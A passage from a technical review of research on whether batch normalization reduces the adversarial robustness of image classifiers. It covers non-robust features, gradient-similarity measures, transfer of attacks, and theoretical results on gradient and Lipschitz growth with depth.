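| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust data set gave a fairly robust classifier, so the fragility of ordinary networks comes partly from the data. But much of the adversarially trained network's robustness did not carry over to this classifier.

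The better-known experiment does the opposite. Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each image, perturbed the image by at most 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm so that an ordinary ResNet-50 predicted that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat".

In one version, the target class was chosen at random. Robust features are then almost useless for predicting the label, so a network has to learn from non-robust ones. Networks trained on these seemingly mislabelled images classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images correctly. In another version, the target was always the next class in the list, so robust features predicted the training labels but indicated the wrong class on the test set. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

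Ilyas and colleagues argued against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that adversarial examples come from overfitting. They reasoned that if adversarial perturbations only exploited the quirks of one trained network, a new network trained on the altered images would learn nothing about unmodified ones. They also acknowledged two limits to their argument. Gabriel Goh found that a little robust information leaks into the random-target set, enough to produce some test accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful, so non-robust features cannot explain every adversarial example.

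### Local input gradient similarity

A network can have low robust accuracy because it has learned few useful features, or because it has learned many but most are fragile. To distinguish these cases, Benz and colleagues treated a network as a set of features with three properties. Usefulness is how well the set predicts the label, measured by clean accuracy. Robust usefulness is how well it predicts the label under attack, measured by robust accuracy. Robustness is meant to be independent of the label. Informally, usefulness is the number of features, and robustness is the ratio of robust to non-robust ones.

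To measure robustness they used local input gradient similarity (LIGS), which compares the gradient of the loss at an image with the gradient at a slightly perturbed copy:

$$\mathrm{LIGS}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\nu}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x,y)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)\rVert}\right].$$

By default, $\nu$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A LIGS of 1 means the two gradients always point the same way, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated on average.

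LIGS fell during standard training on CIFAR-10 and was lower with BN throughout. Benz and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise or with perturbations from one-step and iterative attacks. In adversarial training, LIGS stayed close to 1 with and without BN. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded higher LIGS raised robust accuracy by a large margin and hardly changed clean accuracy.

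These results connect BN to LIGS and LIGS to robust accuracy. The link between LIGS and the features a classifier uses is much weaker, because LIGS measures whether the loss is locally linear. For a linear classifier with the usual logistic loss, the gradient is a positive multiple of the same vector everywhere, so LIGS is exactly 1 whatever features the classifier uses. In the two-coordinate example, LIGS is 1 both before and after rescaling, although the rescaled rule relies almost entirely on a non-robust feature.

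LIGS can also drop with little loss of robustness. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the score of a robust linear classifier makes the gradient change direction from point to point, which lowers LIGS. The ripple barely changes the score, so the classifier remains about as hard to fool. A lower LIGS with BN is therefore good evidence that the loss surface around images is more irregular, but only indirect evidence about robust and non-robust features.

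### Noise, fog and reduced contrast

Image corruptions can be used to test the conjecture without relying on gradients. Nic Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training makes networks better at classifying noisy images and worse at classifying images with fog or reduced contrast. Benz and colleagues confirmed this with VGG16 and inferred that noise mainly damages non-robust features, while fog and low contrast mainly damage robust ones. They then found that, after standard training, VGG16 networks without normalization did better on noise and worse on fog and low contrast than those with it. Leaving out normalization shifted accuracy on each corruption in the same direction as adversarial training did, which fits the conjecture.

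Noise and fog also differ in spatial frequency. Noise changes neighbouring pixels independently, so it mostly disturbs fine detail, while fog and low contrast mostly affect large, smooth areas. Benz and colleagues note that researchers widely regard non-robust features as fine detail, so the explanation based on spatial frequency agrees with the one based on non-robust features.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, tested the role of fine detail on ImageNet. On images that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly but an adversarially trained one did not, removing all but the low frequencies cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. They also took fine detail from images that the ordinary network had misclassified and combined it with the coarse shapes of other images. The hybrid took on the class predicted for the source of the fine detail in only 0.17%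 of cases. Fine detail therefore seems to matter only in combination with the shapes around it, and a network's sensitivity to noise is at best a rough guide to its use of non-robust features.

The corruption results also have simpler explanations. Reducing an image's contrast multiplies every pixel's distance from the mean by a constant. The first convolution passes that constant on to its channels, and instance normalization then divides it out. A network with instance normalization should therefore handle low contrast well whatever features it uses. It did so in Benz and colleagues' test, and they took this as a sign that it depends least on robust features.

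BN with stored statistics does not cancel the constant. In Galloway and colleagues' tests, it lowered VGG8's accuracy on low-contrast images but raised the WideResNet's. Outdated statistics cause much of the accuracy loss with BN on noisy images. The accuracy losses with layer and group normalization are better evidence for the conjecture, because those layers store no statistics.

A newer comparison fits the conjecture less well. Soleymani and colleagues added noise of increasing strength to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images and tested matched networks with and without BN. The networks with BN often stayed accurate at low noise levels and then lost accuracy sharply, while those without it declined gradually. If noise destroys fragile features first and networks with BN rely on them more, those networks should have started losing accuracy earlier.

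### Training on non-robust features alone

Benz and colleagues rebuilt Ilyas and colleagues' data sets from a ResNet-50 and trained ResNet18 on them with and without BN. On the robust data set, LIGS stayed above 0.9. On the random-target set, where only non-robust features predict the label, the network without BN never exceeded chance accuracy of 10%. The network with BN stayed at chance for about 25 epochs while its LIGS rose, then its accuracy began to climb and its LIGS fell sharply. The pattern recurred with different random seeds, and Benz and colleagues concluded that BN is essential for learning non-robust features.

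A network that never rises above 10% accuracy has learned nothing useful, so it does not rely on robust features over non-robust ones. ResNets are designed to rely on BN, and the training schedule may have made it even harder to train one without it. The learning rate on this dataset started at 0.01 and was cut tenfold after 50 epochs and again after 100. Even the network with BN was stuck for half of the first stage, so a network that needed a little longer would have had to start learning at a rate of 0.001.

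*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* reports memorization experiments that provide a useful control. Networks were trained on data with some labels flipped at random. A flipped label has no connection to any feature, robust or not, so a network can only memorize it. Networks with BN fitted the flipped labels better than networks without it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, across five architectures. In LeNet, a small convolutional network, the loss on the images with flipped labels also fell towards zero much faster with BN.

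BN therefore helps networks fit difficult training data in general, including the random-target set. One reason, according to the paper's theory, is that BN multiplies the growth of an outlier's margin in each training step by $(\gamma/\sigma)^2\kappa^2$ for a single channel, where $\gamma$ is the channel's learned scale, $\sigma$ is its batch standard deviation, and $\kappa$ is a geometric factor between 0 and 1. If $\gamma/\sigma$ is 2 and $\kappa$ is 1, the margin grows four times as fast.

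The networks without BN in that study learned, unlike the ResNet18 on the random-target set, but most of their training labels were correct, which gave them easy patterns to start with. Training a ResNet18 without BN on the random-target set, using Fixup initialization and a range of learning rates, would show whether it can learn non-robust features once training works.

### Conflicting features and the order of learning

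When robust and non-robust features both predict the training label, a network can rely on either. Benz and colleagues built such a training set from images in the robust data set, whose robust features indicate some class $t$. They added small perturbations towards the next class, $t+1$, and labelled the images $t+1$.

A network's predictions on unmodified test images show which features it has learned. If it relies on robust features, it has learned to label images that look like class $t$ as $t+1$, and it does the same on the test set. If it relies on non-robust features, it labels test images of class $t$ correctly.

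With BN, the share of predictions that followed the robust features peaked at around 80% within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. The share that followed the non-robust features rose slowly and eventually overtook it. Without BN, the network followed the robust features throughout. The results were similar on the version of the data set that Ilyas and colleagues made from ordinary images.

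This is the best evidence for the conjecture, since both networks trained successfully and ended up using different features. It also gives an order of learning, with robust features first and non-robust ones later. The steady fall in LIGS during standard training is consistent with that order, as is earlier work by Xu and colleagues in which networks learned coarse patterns before fine ones. Haldar and colleagues found that training for longer made networks without BN more robust, but not networks with BN.

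Both networks began with robust features, so another possible explanation is that the network without BN learned too slowly to start relying on non-robust ones before training ended. BN would then speed up a shift that happens in any network. Comparing the two at equal training loss, instead of after equal numbers of epochs, would help show whether BN makes a network favor non-robust features or only learn them sooner.

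The source of the perturbations also affects accuracy, because a perturbation contains features of the network that generated it. When Ilyas and colleagues generated their relabelled sets with an adversarially trained network, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 25.2% with random targets and from 43.7% to 5.8% with fixed ones. They also found that architectures learned more from a ResNet-50's perturbations if that network's adversarial examples transferred to them more often.

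A standard ResNet-50 contains BN, so other networks with BN may learn from its perturbations more easily than networks without BN. One could test this by making the same data set with a network that has no BN, then training networks with and without BN on it.

### Features and attacks that transfer between networks

Benz and colleagues also rebuilt the training images from the last-layer activations of five VGG16 networks, one without normalization and one with each of the four normalization layers. For each set of images, they then measured how accurately the other four networks classified it, and the table gives the average.

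| Network that supplied the features | After standard training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 74% | 80% |
| Batch normalization | 52% | 83% |
| Instance normalization | 37% | 60% |
| Layer normalization | 56% | 73% |
| Group normalization | 56% | 64% |

After standard training, the features of the unnormalized network transferred best. Because robust features tend to transfer well, Benz and colleagues inferred that this network had more of them. The last column casts doubt on this inference. Adversarial training is supposed to leave mainly robust features in every network, yet features from the networks with instance and group normalization still transferred much worse than those from the network with BN, so transfer must also depend on something other than robustness.

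Benz and colleagues found a similar pattern in attacks on ImageNet classifiers. They used an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method to craft perturbations on a ResNet-50, then tested them on six networks, including ResNet-50 itself. The attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time when the source model lacked BN and 74.2% when it had BN. Against Inception-v3, whose architecture is quite unlike ResNet-50's, the rates were 72.1% and 34.2%. Perturbations crafted on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded most often, averaging 97.5%.

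The feature account can explain this result, but it could also have explained the opposite. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features that separately trained networks share, so one might expect a network with BN, which supposedly relies on more of these features, to produce attacks that transfer better. A low LIGS is a simpler explanation, since a perturbation that follows a rapidly changing gradient is likely to be specific to one network.

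### Instance normalization, Fixup and skip connections

Instance, layer and group normalization also lowered LIGS on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so dependence on the mini-batch cannot be the only cause of the more irregular loss surface. Instance normalization usually gave the lowest robust accuracy. Benz and colleagues suggest this is because it removes much of an image's style, such as its overall colour. Changing the style takes large changes to the pixels, so style is probably a robust feature, and a network that cannot use it has to find other cues.

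BN might also lower LIGS simply by making training easier. Benz and colleagues checked this with two other techniques that help deep networks train, skip connections and Fixup initialization. Removing the skip connections from a ResNet20 barely changed LIGS. Removing them from a ResNet56 made a clear difference to LIGS early in training but very little by the end. Fixup initialization gave almost the same clean accuracy as BN and a higher LIGS.

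They also measured how stable the loss gradient was from one training step to the next. Earlier work had proposed that BN helps optimization by stabilizing this gradient. BN made the gradient more stable, while Fixup made it less stable. But instance, layer and group normalization lowered LIGS without stabilizing the gradient nearly as much as BN did. Easier training is therefore not enough to lower LIGS, and normalizing the activations seems to have its own effect.

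### Adversarial bugs at small perturbation sizes

Nakkiran's adversarial examples raised the question of how many ordinary attacks exploit something other than features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues tried to count these attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and showed each successful adversarial image to four more networks trained in the same way from different random starting points. If the average output of these networks hardly changed, the perturbation had exploited a flaw in the attacked network instead of a feature of the data, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

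They measured the change on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between unmodified images of the two classes. In the table, an image is a bug if the change was below 0.1. The table also includes a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. All attacks used 100 steps of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

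| Limit | Standard: accuracy | Standard: bugs among successful attacks | SAM: accuracy | SAM: bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Bugs dominated at 1/255, the $\ell_\infty$ limit that Benz and colleagues used, and almost disappeared at 8/255. Changing the features of the standard CIFAR-10 network took an average $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.013 (about 3.3/255). For SVHN, the average was 0.021 (about 5.4/255). Galloway and colleagues' limits, roughly 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, were also below these averages. The perturbation needed varied widely, so some of those attacks would have changed features. Still, bugs could account for much of the robustness that networks lose with BN at these small limits.

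Other findings also suggest this. Crawford and colleagues found that bugs occur in sharp dips of the loss surface, where the gradient changes direction quickly, and a low LIGS indicates such a surface. Bugs do not transfer, by definition, and attacks crafted on networks with BN transfer poorly. SAM removed many of the bugs without making the features more robust. The average $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to change the features was 0.38 with and without SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. BN could do the reverse and add bugs without changing the features. Applying the same measurement to matched networks with and without BN would test this directly.

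Crawford and colleagues also re-examined the robust data set. A ResNet-50 trained on their version of it kept 42.2% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most successful attacks at 8/255 exploited features, so the network had learned non-robust features from supposedly robust images. This makes the experiment with conflicting features harder to interpret, because it started from such images. It also suggests that the LIGS above 0.9 on the robust data set is weak evidence that a network has avoided non-robust features.

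### Superposition and misleading features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different cause, superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by assigning them directions that overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each at a strength of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the target.

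In small networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition (overlap between features) made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. The evidence for ResNet18 was only indirect. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a few active features at a time, reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, suggesting that fewer features overlapped.

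Gorton and Lewis offer a different explanation for why training on relabelled adversarial images works. In their view, the perturbations combine fragments of many useful features that interfere with one another, so a new network can learn from them even if the data contain no separate class of non-robust features. If this is right, BN could reduce robustness by increasing the overlap between features rather than by favouring particular ones. Gorton and Lewis did not compare networks with and without BN.

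*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the evidence for non-robust features to medical data, including OrganSMNIST, a collection of small images of organs. Zhang and colleagues argue that such features can also cause errors on unmodified images. In their main comparisons, 4.3% to 5.0% of ImageNet validation images were classified correctly by an adversarially trained network but not by an ordinary one. For ResNet-50, removing fine detail from these images corrected the ordinary network's answer on 31.8% of them.

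Part of that recovery comes from selecting images that the ordinary network got wrong, since any change to its predictions on them could only raise its accuracy. A 2% crop at the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but others replaced them and the group's size hardly changed, as one would expect if the network was nearly undecided on many of these images. Still, if non-robust features do mislead networks on some clean images, a small gain in clean accuracy from BN could hide a larger shift in the features the network uses.

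### Retraining only the batch normalization layers

BN multiplies each channel by a learned scale, which can strengthen or weaken that channel. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) used this to test how robust a network can be when it relies on features from standard training. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, froze everything except its BN layers, and then trained those layers on adversarial examples. The BN scales and shifts make up 0.15% of the parameters. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, measured on 1,000 test images.

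| What they trained on attacked images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard network) | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Stored statistics only | 93.6% | 0.1% |
| Scales and shifts only | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Statistics, scales and shifts | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| BN layers of a network with random weights | 56.7% | 2.0% |
| The whole network, from scratch | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Updating only the statistics did not help, which is further evidence that outdated statistics are not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. Updating the statistics and retraining the scales and shifts recovered about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, but greatly reduced clean accuracy. Random features gave almost no robustness, so standard training must have learned something an adversarially robust classifier can use. In most layers, the factor by which BN multiplies each channel fell on average,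 and Walter and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining had turned off some of the fragile features.

The same BN layers can therefore support a fragile classifier or a moderately robust one, depending on the images used to train them. This fits a weaker form of the conjecture, in which BN makes fragile features easy to use and standard training does not discourage their use. But every network in the experiment had BN, so the results do not show whether BN made the features fragile. Adding a trainable scale and shift to each channel of a frozen VGG network without BN would show whether its features are easier to make robust than those of a network with BN.

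## Sensitivity that grows with depth

Batch normalization (BN) can amplify a disturbance in a channel that varies little across natural images. A deep network may contain dozens of BN layers, and their amplifications multiply, so a gain of 20% per layer becomes a factor of 38 after 20 layers and about 9,100 after 50. Researchers have proved strong theorems about this kind of growth, but only for networks with random or specially chosen weights, and the evidence from trained classifiers is much weaker.

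### The information-loss argument

Galloway and colleagues base their own explanation on the means and variances that BN removes. The last layer of a classifier separates clusters of activations with flat boundaries, so it relies on differences in the clusters' positions and spreads. BN's learned scale and shift cannot restore the original values, because the same scale and shift apply to every mini-batch, while the removed means and variances differ between mini-batches.

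Galloway and colleagues also argue that BN distorts relative distances. A clear image and an ambiguous one should produce different activations, but normalization makes them harder to tell apart. If two mini-batches differ in a single image, BN changes the activations of all the images they share, and each further BN layer enlarges the difference.

The claim about distances needs a qualification, because within one mini-batch BN applies the same scale and shift to every image and so preserves relative distances along each channel. But it changes the relative weight of the channels, and it transforms the same image differently in different mini-batches.

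The classes mix in the concentric-circles illustration because of this difference between mini-batches. Galloway and colleagues used two mini-batches of points from circles with radii of 1 and 1.3. Without BN, the classes stayed apart at any depth, although the activations shrank so much that the plot magnifies them 100 times. With BN, a linear network still applies an affine map to each mini-batch, which turns the circles into nested ellipses. The classes mix when the plot overlays two mini-batches that went through different affine maps. With running statistics, both mini-batches would go through the same map and the classes would stay apart.

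### Depth and batch size on MNIST

To see how depth matters after training, Galloway and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with up to 60 layers of 384 units, at a range of batch sizes. They set the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. They trained networks with BN for 10 epochs and those without it for 40, because the networks without BN converged more slowly. They then attacked the networks with an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method.

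Networks with BN did not learn beyond a certain depth. This limit rose with the batch size and levelled off at around 40 layers, close to what Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) had predicted in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*. Among networks of up to about 25 layers, which reached reasonable clean accuracy, robustness fell as the batch size grew. With BN, few settings gave both good clean accuracy and good robustness, although networks without BN could achieve both.

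The trend with batch size is hard to reconcile with the information-loss argument. In a larger batch, each image has less influence on the statistics, so swapping one should disturb the others less and robustness should improve. The trend with depth is unclear. After 40 epochs, networks with BN had poor robustness at both ends of the depth range. For networks without BN, the main text reports that robustness increased with depth, but an appendix reports little or no relationship.

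Galloway and colleagues also estimated how much information the networks' outputs retained about the input. Naming one of ten digits takes 3.32 bits, and identifying one of the 60,000 training images takes 15.87 bits. Accurate networks with BN had low estimates, with a minimum of 4.26 bits. The estimate passed 10 bits near the depth at which training failed.

Without BN, the values were about the same as that minimum or lower, for example 4.21 bits with 10 layers and 4.06 with 60, with a margin of error of 0.32 bits. The networks without BN therefore retained no more information than those with it, yet they were more robust. This counts against the idea that BN reduces robustness by discarding information, and against Galloway and colleagues' suggestion that networks with BN may compress their inputs too much. However, the estimate covers only the final class probabilities, so it doesn't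 show what happens in the hidden layers.

### Exploding gradients in random networks

The predicted depth limit comes from mean-field theory, which describes very wide networks through averages over their random weights. Yang and colleagues analysed infinitely wide, fully connected networks with BN in every layer, no skip connections and normally distributed weights. They assumed that the weights in the gradient calculation are independent of those in the forward pass, and that deep in the network, the activation vectors of all images in a batch have the same length and the same angle between any two. In simulations, networks with most of the common nonlinear functions reached this state.

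Under these assumptions, the squared length of the gradient $g$ grows by a constant factor $\lambda$ for each layer that it passes back through. Over $L$ layers,

$$\lVert g_{\text{first}}\rVert^2 \approx \lambda^{L}\,\lVert g_{\text{last}}\rVert^2 .$$

Yang and colleagues proved that $\lambda$ exceeds 1 for all nonlinear functions that lead to this state, except constant ones. It is smallest for linear layers, where it equals $(B-2)/(B-3)$ for a batch of $B$ images. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, $\lambda$ falls towards $\pi/(\pi-1)\approx 1.467$ as the batch grows.

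A rough calculation for large batches gives the same number. After BN, a channel's values roughly follow a standard normal distribution. ReLU sets half of them to zero, so a small disturbance keeps half its squared size on average. The variance of the ReLU's output is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}=0.341$. The next layer's random weights change neither quantity on average, and BN then divides both by 0.341 to restore a variance of 1. The disturbance's squared size therefore grows by a factor of 0.5/0.341, or 1.467.

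Without BN, the usual choice of initial weights multiplies squared sizes by 2, which offsets the ReLU's halving. BN multiplies them by more than 2 because subtracting the mean first leaves less variation to scale up. Rescaling the initial weights cannot help, since BN cancels their scale. A larger constant $c$ in BN's formula reduces the growth but does not eliminate it.

Over 50 ReLU layers, a factor of 1.467 makes the gradient about 14,000 times longer. Over 50 linear layers with batches of 64 images, the gradient becomes only 1.5 times longer. A longer gradient helps an attacker because the same small step in the image changes the loss more.

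Yang and colleagues illustrated the effect on the inputs with two mini-batches of 64 points on a circle that differed in one point. In a random linear network with BN, the two batches started with a correlation close to 1 and quickly became dissimilar. Galloway and colleagues took their argument about swapping a single image from this work.

The theory offers limited evidence about trained classifiers because it describes networks before training. Yang and colleagues found that gradient sizes varied far less between layers after a single training step. Networks deep enough for severe gradient explosion do not train, so they never become classifiers that someone could attack. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Bjorck and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for residual networks, where BN seems to improve the gradients.

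The explosion can be avoided. In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023) constructed a network with BN whose gradients stay bounded at any depth. It has linear activations, as many images in a batch as units in a layer, and random orthogonal weights, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Its BN layers do not subtract the mean. If the images in the batch are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, their activations become perpendicular at an exponential rate with depth. BN then rescales them very little, and the gradient stops growing.

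The bound is loose. It limits the average logarithm of the gradient's length to a constant times the fifth power of the width, which for a width of 100 units is ten billion times the constant. The bound therefore rules out unlimited growth with depth but still allows large gradients.

The construction also needs the images to be linearly independent. When Meterez and colleagues repeated some CIFAR-10 images within a batch, the gradients exploded with depth. Repeated images have identical activations in every layer, but slightly changing the copies can make the batch linearly independent. The network then drives the images towards perpendicular directions. Most batches the researchers drew from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were linearly independent, but a worst-case perturbation could exploit the exceptions.

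### Two nearly identical batches

Soleymani and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about the network's Lipschitz constant. They write a batch as a matrix $X$ with one row for each of $k$ images and one column for each of $k$ features. Each layer multiplies $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $W$ and then divides every column by its length, again without subtracting the mean.

The smallest case has two images with two features each. Batch A contains the images $(1, 1)$ and $(0.01, -0.01)$, and batch B contains $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. The Euclidean distance between the batches is 0.014. But the columns of B are identical, so B is rank-deficient, while the columns of A are 1.1 degrees apart.

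In this example, each layer rotates the features by 30 degrees, which replaces the two columns with a weighted sum and a weighted difference. The difference is short because the columns are nearly equal, and scaling it back to full length magnifies whatever distinguished them. The tangent of the angle between A's columns doubles at every layer, so after ten layers the columns are 87 degrees apart. Batch B's columns have no difference to magnify, so they stay parallel. The outputs for A and B then differ by at least 0.97, about 69 times the initial difference. If the initial difference were half as large, only one more layer would be needed to separate the outputs as far. The initial difference can therefore shrink exponentially with depth while the outputs stay far apart.

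The general theorem says that for every width $k\ge 2$ there are positive constants $C$ and $\gamma$ such that, for every depth $m$, some choice of orthogonal weights gives a network $F_m$ with

$$\sup_{X\ne Y}\frac{\lVert F_m(X)-F_m(Y)\rVert}{\lVert X-Y\rVert}\;\ge\; C\,e^{\gamma m}.$$

The proof tracks how close the columns are to being perpendicular and equal in length, using a quantity called isotropy:

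$$I(X)=\frac{\left(s_1^2\,s_2^2\cdots s_k^2\right)^{1/k}}{\tfrac{1}{k}\left(s_1^2+s_2^2+\dots+s_k^2\right)}.$$

Here $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the singular values of $X$, which measure how far the matrix stretches its input in different directions. Isotropy is 1 for perpendicular columns of equal length and 0 for a rank-deficient batch. For two columns of length 1, it is the sine of the angle between them. The argument then has four steps:

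1. By a result of Meterez and colleagues, a random rotation followed by BN raises isotropy on average. Some rotation must do at least as well as the average. Choosing it at each layer multiplies isotropy by at least a fixed factor $r>1$ until it reaches a chosen level $1-\eta$.
2. The first batch starts with a smallest singular value of $\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small enough that $m$ layers just suffice to reach that level.
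3. The second batch is the same matrix with its smallest singular value set to zero. It lies at a distance of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ from the first and is rank-deficient. Rotating and rescaling columns cannot raise its rank, so it stays rank-deficient in every layer.
4. A rank-deficient matrix differs from a full-rank one by at least the smallest singular value of the full-rank one. High isotropy keeps that value above some constant $\sqrt\delta$ for the first batch's output, so the ratio of output to input difference is at least $\sqrt{\delta/\varepsilon}$.

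For $k=2$ and $\eta=\tfrac12$, the guaranteed growth is about 4.9% per layer, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 7.8 for 50 layers and 86 for 100. The growth is much slower than in the 30-degree example because the proof relies on the average rotation.

The idealized result also depends less on depth than the formula suggests. In the two-image example, a rotation by 45 degrees makes A's columns perpendicular in a single layer, however small the initial difference. This is possible because the formula leaves out the constant $c$. With $c=10^{-5}$, one BN layer can stretch a difference by at most $1/\sqrt{c}$, or about 316, so larger factors require several layers. Soleymani and colleagues state that their conclusion still holds qualitatively when the formula includes such a constant.

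Soleymani and colleagues turn the same pair of batches into an adversarial example by adding a linear classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs. The rank-deficient batch is the clean input, and its full-rank neighbour is the adversarial one. The outputs' distance from the boundary does not shrink with depth, but the perturbation between the inputs shrinks like $e^{-\gamma m}$. With the constants above and 50 layers, a perturbation of 0.045 changes the label of an input of length 1.41.

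The theorem also extends to BN with mean subtraction and to networks with ReLU. The ReLU version adds 2 to every normalized value, which keeps all values positive, so the ReLU never changes them. This shows that the instability can occur in networks with ReLU layers, but it is little evidence about networks in which ReLU sets some values to zero.

### Noise within and outside an image's singular subspace

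In experiments with two features, Soleymani and colleagues chose each rotation from a grid to maximize isotropy. For the constructed pair of batches, the ratio of output to input difference grew exponentially with depth. Applying a random rotation to both batches gave the same growth. But for random pairs of nearby batches, both the median and the 95th percentile of the ratio stayed almost flat. Random noise would rarely fall in a direction that produces exponential growth, although an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation might find one.

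The experiments with real images use a different matrix, the grid of pixel values in a single image. A singular value decomposition writes this grid as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column profile and one row profile. In MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a few patterns account for most of the image. Soleymani and colleagues compared noise that changes only the strengths of the existing patterns with independent noise on every pixel, which introduces new patterns. They also tested random offsets to whole rows or columns. All four types of noise had equal energy before the pixel values were clipped to the valid range.

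The first test used a ResNet56 with BN, already trained on CIFAR-10. Noise that kept to the existing patterns reduced the network's accuracy, confidence and margin (the lead of the correct class) much less than pixel noise did. Small convolutional networks with BN behaved similarly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Matched networks without BN declined more gradually, most clearly on MNIST under pixel noise and under row and column offsets.

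The row and column offsets are a problem for the proposed mechanism. Each adds a single pattern, and in Soleymani and colleagues' measurements they often left the image's effective rank unchanged or lowered it. Yet they harmed the ResNet56 substantially more than noise within the existing patterns did, so the damage does not simply follow the increase in rank. The results fit better with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which any pattern outside the image's original subspace is harmful.

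These tests also don't match the theorem exactly, because they change the rank of one image's pixel grid, while the theorem is about the rank of a batch with one row per image. Convolutional layers reduce this mismatch somewhat, because BN pools values from every position in an image, so each patch acts like another row. But a low-rank pixel grid does not make the matrix of patches and channels rank-deficient in every layer.

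Other explanations are possible. Noise within the existing patterns leaves the black rows and columns around an MNIST digit black, which could help any classifier, with or without BN. Clipping may also remove more energy from some types of noise than from others, especially on MNIST, where many pixels are already at their minimum or maximum value. The ResNet56 test did not include a network without BN, so it cannot show how much of the difference between noise types is due to BN.

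### Fixed statistics and shallow networks

In Soleymani and colleagues' theorem, all images in a batch share statistics computed from that batch, and the final classifier labels the batch as a whole. A deployed network labels one image at a time, and in inference mode each BN layer is a fixed affine map. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to the classifiers that people attack.

However, fixed statistics do not necessarily remove the amplification. Suppose the stored column lengths in the 30-degree example come from batch B. Every layer is then the same linear map, which leaves the image $(1,1)$ unchanged and doubles a disturbance in one other direction, so ten layers magnify that disturbance 1,024 times. As in the tilting account, the cause is a direction in which the training data do not vary, but here the rescaling compounds over many layers. The ReLU calculation for random networks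 also works with fixed statistics.

Trained weights may not produce such compounding, because the theorem uses weights chosen to maximize the separation, which ordinary training does not aim to do. In Galloway and colleagues' matched VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy lost with BN did not grow with depth, and the 19-layer network with BN was slightly more robust than the 13-layer one. Robust accuracy cannot fall below zero and does not directly measure the Lipschitz constant, but exponential growth in the sensitivity that attacks exploit should have had some visible effect on it.

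A single BN layer also sharply lowered robustness in Galloway and colleagues' shallow MNIST network. The effect therefore does not require depth, though depth could make it worse in some architectures. In *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks*, Ghose, Gupta and colleagues instead link vulnerability to the geometry of normalized activations, which tend to lie near the surface of a sphere.

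### Limits on the spectral norm

Capping each layer's spectral norm can prevent amplification from compounding. If no layer in a chain stretches its input by more than a factor of 1, neither does the whole chain. BN undermines this guarantee when the cap applies only to the convolutions, because it cancels any uniform shrinking of their weights.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* reports this compensation in trained networks. In a small network on MNIST, tighter limits on the convolution led to a larger spectral norm in the BN layer after it, and the norm of the two layers combined fell only slightly. The limits reduce only the largest stretching factors instead of shrinking all the weights equally, which may be why BN did not cancel their effect completely. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, some pairs of convolution and BN layers had norms well above 1 even though every convolution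 had a norm of 1. If 17 such pairs in a plain chain each had a norm of 2, they could stretch a disturbance by a factor of up to 131,072.

The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18 on clean images and under projected gradient descent (PGD). "Limited" means the convolutional and fully connected layers had a spectral norm of at most about 1.

| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
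|---|---|---|---|---|
| With BN, not limited | 99.4% | 15.3% | 94.8% | 22.2% |
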